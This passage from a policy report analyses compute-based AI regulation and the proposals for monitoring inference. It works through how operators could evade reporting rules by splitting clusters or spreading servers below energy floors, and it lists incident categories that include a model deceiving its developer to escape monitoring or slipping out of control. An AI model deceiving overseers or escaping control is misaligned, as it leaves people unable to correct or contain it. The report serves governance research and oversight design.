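| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The developer | At release; incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services |
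| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The developer | At release; incidents within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in 2027.

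The difference between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American thresholds of 10²⁶ already matters for real models. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek's main training run for V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another 3% or so from later training would take the model past the European threshold, but passing the American ones would require about ten times as much compute in total. V4-Pro is therefore probably outside the California and New York laws, although anyone can download it and run it on three servers.

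Models that fit on a laptop are further below the threshold. One with 27 billion parameters would need about 617 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 19 times as many as V4-Pro was trained on. The American thresholds therefore leave out most of the models that people can run privately.

### What developers have to disclose

The thresholds determine who has to report, but the reports need not include compute figures. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a frontier model must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Developers above the revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply without disclosing how many FLOP it used for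 training, how many tokens its customers use, or where the model runs.

New York has the same list and also requires large developers to register. They must file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. The state opened the registration portal on November 10, 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

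The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so running a replica in a New York data center brings a model under the law. Most of the duties still fall on the company that trained it. A company counts as a frontier developer in either state only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on training. An operator that rents 8,000 accelerators to run someone else's model does not qualify on that basis.

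### Ten data centers below the cluster limit

Executive Order 14110 also had a separate duty for hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. This applied to any company, organization or individual, whether or not they trained models. The order defined such a cluster by three conditions:

- The machines are together in a single data center.
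- Network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connect them, directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum is 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI".

If an accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, it takes 100,000 of them to reach the limit. Now suppose an operator has ten data centers with 50,000 each:

one site = 50,000 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the limit

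ten sites = 10 × 5 × 10¹⁹ = 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, five times the limit

The operator would not have had to report any of them, because the order counted each data center separately. The order also didn't specify a number format. At 8-bit precision an H100 is twice as fast, so each site would just reach the limit, and to avoid reporting, an operator would need slightly smaller sites.

At 30% of their maximum speed, the ten sites could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. If the operator used that compute to train a model, it would still have had to report the model, because the rule for models applied wherever the training took place. If it used the sites for inference instead, they could process about 65 trillion tokens a day with a model that has 10¹¹ active parameters. The order had no other rule that would have alerted the government to this inference.

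An inference operator might not have needed separate sites to be exempt. The 8,000 H100s in the 1,000-site example have a combined maximum of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 8% of the limit, so they would have been exempt in a single building too. A much larger operator could have put 100,000 accelerators in one building, with slower lines between the groups that each hold one replica. Each group would then arguably have been a separate cluster. This arrangement would barely slow inference because the replicas run independently, but training would lose most of the chips' speed.

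The limit referred to a theoretical maximum capacity "for training AI", and the same chips can usually handle both training and inference. The government would therefore have had a good case against an owner who argued that its inference fleet had no capacity for training because it was never used that way.

The order had separate provisions for cloud customers. One directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. By default, the rule would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster meeting the three conditions, so a customer could have avoided it by dividing the run among smaller data centers. Another provision would have required foreign resellers to keep the name, address, and means of payment of each foreigner who opened a cloud account through them, along with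 the IP address and time of each access. This provision did not depend on what customers did with the machines, and it might have been the most useful one in the order for tracing an inference operation.

### Inference in place of training

Training thresholds rest on the assumption that more training computation makes a model more capable, and therefore more dangerous if misused. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this link, because a user can improve a model's performance after training by using more computation on each task. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference.

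The example implies an exchange rate. Four tenfold increases in inference replace three tenfold increases in training, so each one is worth about 5.6 times more training. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training computation. The range makes a large difference over four steps:

| Each tenfold increase in inference is worth | 10,000 times more inference is worth | The 10²⁴ model performs like one trained with |
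|---|---|---|
| 3 times more training | 81 times more | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5.6 times more training | 1,000 times more | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10 times more training | 10,000 times more | 10²⁸ FLOP |

At the low end, the amplified model would pass the European threshold but stay just below the American ones. Real reasoning models offer some support for the general idea. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without reasoning would need about ten times more training computation to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Programs can check answers in those subjects, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

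Running 10,000 times more inference on a single task requires little hardware. Suppose the smaller model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so one with 10,000 times more inference takes 2 × 10¹⁷. One H100 at 30% of its maximum speed could do that in about 11 minutes. Five billion such answers would use as much compute as training the larger model.

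Someone with a few hundred hard questions therefore saves an enormous amount of compute by running a small model for longer on each one, while a company with a billion users does not. Ord expects people to scale up inference at first for a few important tasks, perhaps by a factor of 100,000.

*The Inference Gap* calls the same problem a "threshold decoupling gap" and adds that developers have an incentive to exploit it. A company could deliberately keep a training run below a threshold and make up the difference with inference, gaining capabilities close to the frontier without falling under the stricter rules.

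Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. After a few tenfold increases, extra inference often stops helping until researchers find better methods. The 10,000-fold example may already be at or beyond this plateau for many tasks. However, researchers have been raising the plateau. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

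Large models also benefit from extra inference. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will probably stay ahead of the small model if both get the same additional thinking time. Ord therefore expects the most capable systems to remain those trained with a lot of computation. A threshold would still identify these systems, but it would be a less reliable guide to how dangerous the models below it are. If the threshold stays fixed, it becomes less reliable over time, because each improvement in inference methods makes models just under it more capable.

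### Where the rules reach inference

The laws do cover some inference, mostly inside the companies that train models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act include the computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's training total. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach a model to reason, is mostly inference and can be a large part of the total. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for earlier training when it developed Grok 4. Neither law counts the computation used to answer customers' questions, even when it runs on the same machines.

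It is less clear how the two American laws treat inference that produces training data. A developer might use an existing model to write millions of worked solutions and then train a new model on them. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 this way, on the output of many runs of o1. Lawyers could argue about whether those runs are part of the new model's "original training run". Ord thinks inference used in training counts toward the European threshold, but notes that European oversight applies only once a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could keep improving a model internally, and use it heavily, before then.

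California and New York partly fill this gap with rules on internal use. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which in New York the state must agree to. A government could learn from them that a model is dangerous before its release, which it could not learn from a count of customers' requests. But the summaries need not include how many replicas the company runs or for how long.

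According to Ord, the European Code of Practice requires developers to take inference computation into account when they test models. A test that allowed only quick answers would underestimate a model that does much better with time to reason, as the laptop model in the previous section did. The amount of reasoning a test allows could therefore determine whether a model appears dangerous.

It is hard to choose how much inference to allow in a test. A developer testing thousands of questions can't use 100,000 times the usual computation on each one, but a determined user needs to do so only once. Developers could test with several smaller amounts of computation and check whether the score is still rising at the largest. A rising score would at least show that the test had not reached the model's limit.

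Incident reports are the only part of these laws that deals directly with what happens after a model reaches customers. California's legislature said the purpose of these reports is to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. Developers there must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, they must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. Both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

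The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

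A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The distillation operations that Anthropic discovered would almost certainly not have qualified, and neither would an attack in which a hacker closely directed a model, even if the damage was very expensive.

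Reporting also depends on the developer learning of an incident. A developer that runs its own model may have records of the conversations, but one that publishes the weights may learn of an incident only from the news. If the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, California encourages a report but does not require one. The legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for additional legislation.

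### Energy reports as an indirect record

Rules on reporting electricity use don't require anyone to decide which computation counts as training. A data center uses power for both training and inference, so its energy report includes inference even if no one identifies it separately.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* in the House in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. Both bills would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year.

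A similar bill in 2024 would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The current bill's chances in the House will improve when Democrats take control in January, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The next table compares both floors with some sites from earlier examples. The power figures are approximate and include some cooling, which the European floor excludes.

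| Site | Power | Share of the EU floor | Share of the US bill's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-H100 server | 10 kilowatts | 2% | 0.02% |
| One replica of V4-Pro, on 24 H100s | 34 kilowatts | 7% | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 | 2.5 megawatts | 5 times the floor | 5% |
| 1,000 eight-H100 servers in one building | 10 megawatts | 20 times the floor | 20% |
| One of the ten sites with 50,000 accelerators | 70 megawatts | 140 times the floor | 1.4 times the floor |

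All ten of the sites that avoided the executive order's cluster rule would have to report under the American bill. Energy thresholds can therefore reveal an operation split across sites if each site is still large. A site with one server, however, is 50 times too small for the European rule and 5,000 times too small for the American bill. An operator could avoid both by spreading the 1,000 servers over just 21 sites, each of which would draw less than 500 kilowatts.

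The American bill has a provision against dividing a facility into smaller ones. It adds together facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". It doesn't define "connected", but in context the word probably means sites that physically adjoin or share power lines, since counting internet connections would include almost all data centers. On that reading, ten sites in ten states would count separately.

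For sites above the reporting threshold, the reports would let a monitor use measured power instead of estimating it from cooling fans. But outsiders can already estimate power fairly well, and the reports would not show which models a site runs. They would also come only once a year, long after a short operation had ended.

The bill's definition of an AI data center names inference, training, fine-tuning and deployment, but the bill does not require operators to report how much energy each one used. It would, however, require the EPA to write guidelines for calculating "carbon intensity per task". To calculate this, an operator would need to decide what counts as a task and estimate the energy each task uses. If the EPA defined a task as one request to a model, the reports could include figures that no major provider publishes now, though a site-wide average would not reveal unusual customers.

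Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose each data center's owner, energy use and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Knowing the owners would let a government add up each company's sites, which it cannot do from energy figures alone. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress would have operators report to the states and would lower the reporting threshold to 25 megawatts of peak demand, which is half the Beyer–Barragán threshold but still 2,500 times the power of a single server.

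### Are training thresholds still useful?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as an initial filter. They argue that training computation is related to a model's capabilities, easy to count and known early, and that outsiders can check it. In their view, it should determine which models get a closer look, and tests should then determine what precautions those models need. Ord similarly says the thresholds are popular because they let regulators concentrate on a handful of systems and leave almost everyone else alone.

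*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker concludes that the thresholds governments have written will probably fail to reduce risk.

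Heim and Koessler also regard training computation as an imperfect measure of risk, so the disagreement is largely about the consequences of mistakes. A filter that selects a harmless model creates some testing and paperwork for its developer, while one that misses a dangerous model lets it escape closer scrutiny. The growth of inference scaling and of capable open-weight models makes missing a dangerous model more likely, which strengthens Hooker's criticism. Still, the laws would not necessarily work better without any threshold, because regulators would then need another way to choose among thousands of models.

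The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is low. California's regulators have less flexibility because, as Ord points out, SB 53 does not allow them to switch to thresholds based on capability. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Ord also considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose developers have prepared them to use a lot of inference. This would cover more of the models that inference scaling makes dangerous, but it would make the rule more complicated.

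SB 53 directs the department to look for a definition that lets developers work out in advance whether it covers them, uses a simple calculation, and can be verified by outsiders. Training computation meets the first two criteria fairly well. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, and can estimate the computation by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. Outsiders can easily check the result only if the developer publishes both numbers.

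A compute threshold would work less well for inference than for training, because a company can't know before release how popular its model will be, there is no obvious way to total its requests, and several providers may each hold part of the records. Total inference compute would also be a poor measure of danger. The 1,000-site service would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 500 days of answering ordinary questions, while a thousand long answers about a biological weapon would use about a billionth of that.

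## Proposals for reporting and verifying inference

A government that wanted to track inference would have to collect more than a FLOP total. Researchers and legislators have suggested customers' names, the locations of chips, counts of operations and the testimony of staff. Most of them had training in mind, so the proposals vary in how well they cope with inference that an operator has spread out:

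| Proposal | What a government would learn | Who supplies it | Spreading it could catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents chips, and for how many hours | Cloud companies | Many accounts at one company | Identity checks, plus data sharing to cover several companies |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is and who owns it | Manufacturers and owners | Many data centers | Inspections or new security hardware |
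| Reports of total capacity | How many chips a company controls | Owners and renters | Many data centers | Paperwork |
| Operation counters | How much each chip computes | The chips themselves | Many data centers | Years of development, then new chips |
| Securing a model's weights | Where every copy runs | Developers | Undeclared sites and private devices | No downloads, and fewer places to run the model |
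| Whistleblower programs and interviews | What staff know | Employees | Any operation with enough staff | Protecting people who speak up |

### Identifying cloud customers

A "know your customer" rule for computing would require companies that rent out AI chips to check who their customers are, as banks must. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes checks on a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. It also describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the cloud company add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not need to see the customer's data or code.

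This suits a long training run. If an H100 works at 30% of its maximum speed, the 10²⁶ FLOP in the American laws take:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 93 million chip-hours

Suppose the warning comes at 10% of that, or 9.3 million chip-hours. The same rule treats these three customers very differently:

| Customer | Chip-hours per day | Time until the warning |
|---|---|---|
| A training run on 50,000 H100s | 1.2 million | 8 days |
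| An inference service on 8,000 H100s | 192,000 | 48 days |
| One replica of V4-Pro on 24 H100s | 576 | 44 years |

The training run would still have ten weeks to go when the warning came, leaving time to ask questions. But the 8,000-chip service could be an ordinary chatbot, and a criminal group could be running the single replica. Any inference service that runs long enough will also set off the warning, unless the count restarts. If the count restarts every month, the 8,000-chip service never sets off the warning.

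Chip-hours are an even less suitable measure when customers buy answers instead of renting chips. A thousand long answers from V4-Pro take about five and a half minutes of one H100's time, which is too little to trigger any threshold. A cloud company that rents chips to a chatbot company doesn't learn who the chatbot's users are, so an identification rule would have to apply to both companies.

The cost would be modest for a single cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Heim and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of monitoring highly feasible because cloud companies already record chip types, hours and network use for billing and fraud detection. Heim and colleagues also describe classifiers that recognized training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though a classifier for training would not identify a particular kind of inference.

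Monitoring is harder when a customer uses several companies. A customer who divided a 10²⁶ FLOP job equally among 11 of them would run less than 10% of it at each. To detect this, a common authority would need the companies to report customer names and chip-hours. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, while California's SB 1047, which never became law, also had duties for companies that provide computing power.

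### Registering chips and checking where they are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how rival governments could check each other's compliance. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because hidden sites may be hard to find, developers can make many data centers work as one, and the chips come through a narrow supply chain.

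Inspectors could start with existing methods such as visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Remote checks would replace most visits. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time how long it takes to reply with a copy signed with its secret key. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. The main danger is that someone extracts the key and puts it in another device at the permitted location.

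A chip registry would fill one of the largest gaps in monitoring inference spread across data centers. It could show that a single company owns the eight chips in each of 1,000 towns, which no electricity company or landlord would know, but it would not show what the chips were doing. Remote checks would need new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and they would miss chips that smugglers have already removed from the records.

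Current American proposals deal more with where chips go when sold. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill from Senators Ricketts, Cortez Masto and others, would require a license to export, re-export or transfer certain chips within a country. A license creates a record of the declared buyer. But because the requirement applies to exports, it would not produce a register of the chips in American data centers, which hold most of the world's AI computing capacity.

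A government could also ask each company to report its total computing capacity. This needs no new technology and would close the gap in Executive Order 14110 that let an operator with ten data centers avoid reporting. To cover the 1,000-site service too, the reporting threshold would have to be much lower than the order's, perhaps 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Chips and buildings on that scale cost roughly $54 million at the rate Epoch AI uses, so few small businesses would have to report.

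The rule would need to cover rented chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the capacity they use. It would also depend on honest answers unless inspectors or sales records could confirm them.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The strictest proposal for registering hardware is a draft international agreement that Scher and other researchers published in 2025. Rahman, who calls it the most restrictive compute governance proposal in the literature, gives its terms:

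- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and on fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP
- monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- registration and monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s

The FLOP limits apply to training, but registration depends on the hardware, so it would also cover inference clusters. V4-Pro needs 24 H100s, so even a single replica would have to be registered. The 1,000 sites in the main example have eight H100s each and would not have to register. If the operator instead served a mixture-of-experts model of the same speed, each replica would need about six servers, or 48 chips, and every site would have to register.

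A limit on computing power is poorly suited to inference, though, because a replica primarily needs enough memory to hold the model. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Sixteen H200s therefore have more memory than 24 H100s without exceeding the limit, and V4-Pro would probably fit on them. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing power. The recommendation is about hidden training, but the argument for it is at least as strong for inference.

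Such a low limit would require a lot of monitoring. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers have sold were all in clusters just above the limit, there would be about 1.2 million clusters to monitor. The real number would be far smaller because most chips are in large data centers, but the monitored clusters would include those at many universities and ordinary companies. Laptops would remain far below the limit.

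### Verifying deployment between rival states

An agreement might allow a powerful model to be widely used only after it passes certain tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a rule into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, confirm that the test results are genuine, account for all the work in known data centers, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

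Baker and colleagues' proposal covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The 1,000-site service, with 8,000 chips, is large enough to be covered, but one replica on 24 chips is too small. They chose this scope to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A government could therefore implement the scheme perfectly and still learn nothing about a private server running V4-Pro.

Accounting for all the work is also much less reassuring for inference than for training. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier checks the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Take 8,000 H100s over a 30-day month:

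8,000 × 24 × 30 = 5.76 million chip-hours

If the verifier confirms 99% of these hours, 57,600 remain unexplained each month. At that rate, a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 130 years. But at 30% of the chips' maximum speed, one month's unexplained hours would be enough for V4-Pro to generate over 600 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. An accounting error too small to hide a training run of that size could therefore hide a very large inference service.

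Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical for many agreements but difficult because of "the requirement that all inference be known and monitored". Their most promising answer is to prevent the weights from spreading. The developer would use strong security to keep them inside a data center that the verifier watches closely, so nobody would have to search the world for other copies. This approach would rule out downloads and private installations, and it comes too late for V4-Pro or any other model whose weights are already public.

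They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow line to the outside, enough for text but not for gradients. In the model from the 1,000-site example, 128 H100s would need about 6 megabits per second to serve users. On a 10-megabit line, one uncompressed gradient exchange would take almost two days. Training methods have since improved, and Rahman's simulator assumes that developers can compress exchanges 150-fold with little loss of quality, which would shorten this one to about 18 minutes. The limit would still make secret training harder and slow down anyone trying to steal the weights, but it wouldn't affect harmful inference because it leaves enough bandwidth for all the text.

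Counters inside the chips would measure both inference and training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of tiny security blocks, each holding a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has performance counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, so they have little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Secure versions might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. A small but dangerous job would still barely change the count.

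People may notice things that these devices can't detect. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three that use technology (security features in the chips, network taps and sensors) and three that use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They expect that skilled opponents could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programs could start with little preparation.

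How well such programs work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% if 50 people know and 6% if three do. An operator who needs technicians at 1,000 sites is therefore more likely to be exposed by one of them than by a power meter, although the technicians may not know what the servers are for. These programs can't expose someone who runs a single server with no staff.

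### What the bills in Congress would cover

In December 2026, members of Congress were considering three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | Main control | When it would affect inference |
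|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July 2026, since revised | Evaluation by independent organizations, without binding federal safety standards | When the government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's bill of December 3 | A license for each advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2 | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Before a company uses the model internally or releases it |

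According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 with the stated purpose of overseeing both the development and deployment of frontier AI. Its definitions are narrower than that purpose. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including any later substantial modification, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or started to. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from the same office, counts a model's use and deployment as possible sources of catastrophic risk, but only if the risk comes from a frontier developer's actions. Under these definitions, the bill would not cover a company that ran V4-Pro for a billion people, because V4-Pro is below the threshold and the company didn't train it.

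The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced as part of a larger AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could therefore prevent public inference from starting. However, the approval would apply to the model itself, and a criminal network can still use a model that behaves well in tests.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and the draft text two weeks later, Targeted News Service reported. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Government evaluators would also test models before internal use, so they could see a model before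 its developer set thousands of copies to work on research.

The draft also comes closest to limiting inference itself. It would let CAISI make companies set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Many copies of a model would do such research, planning experiments and writing code largely through inference, so enforcing a ban would require some record of what those copies did.

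In describing the three proposals, Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement to report how many tokens a service processes or where its replicas run. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. All three proposals will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January.

A law could at least require a developer to report how it makes a model available. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball defines four "distribution modes": downloadable weights, open-source release, hosted inference, and distribution on devices. A regulator could use the mode to judge whether a provider is likely to have records of requests. Ball's draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version, so a company that altered an open-weight model and ran it privately would have a developer's responsibilities.

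### Objections to monitoring computation

The most common objection is privacy, which applies to some of these proposals much more than others. A chip's location or a company's total capacity reveals almost nothing about an individual user. Egan and Heim's chip-hour warnings don't involve inspecting customers' data, and remote location checks can identify the country a chip is in without revealing its address. Baker and colleagues still warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose restricting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

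Trade secrets raise a similar problem for companies and states. Re-running an operator's work, for example, requires access to the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data center that both sides trust, but concede that building one would be "a tall order". They also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that hide the data and run only code both sides have approved. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state. A domestic regulator has an easier job, because a company can go to court if officials leak its secrets.

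Small operators would struggle to meet duties designed for OpenAI, and the usual answer is to exempt them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act would have required transparency and incident reports from all frontier developers, but a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration only from those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such exemptions leave little frontier training uncovered, since a company with a small budget can't train a frontier model. They would leave more inference uncovered, because one replica of V4-Pro needs only about $1.3 million worth of chips and buildings, less than a seven-hundredth of the spending threshold.

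Some critics would prefer to regulate companies or harmful uses, without considering computation at all. The spending tiers are a step toward regulating companies. They would cover everything a large developer does, including inference, without anyone having to decide how to add up its requests. But they would miss a small company that runs someone else's powerful model, for the same reason a training threshold does.

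Rules on use can apply to that company and to a person with a laptop. Hacking a hospital is a crime whether the attacker uses a data center, a phone or no AI at all. The SAFE AI Act would add liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties, regardless of how much inference was involved. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act would have left states free to regulate deployment, so rules on use could have existed alongside federal rules on development.

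Laws of this kind still need someone to discover the harmful use. A provider may notice it in its logs while it is happening, but if the model runs on a private machine, the first evidence may be victims arriving at a hospital.
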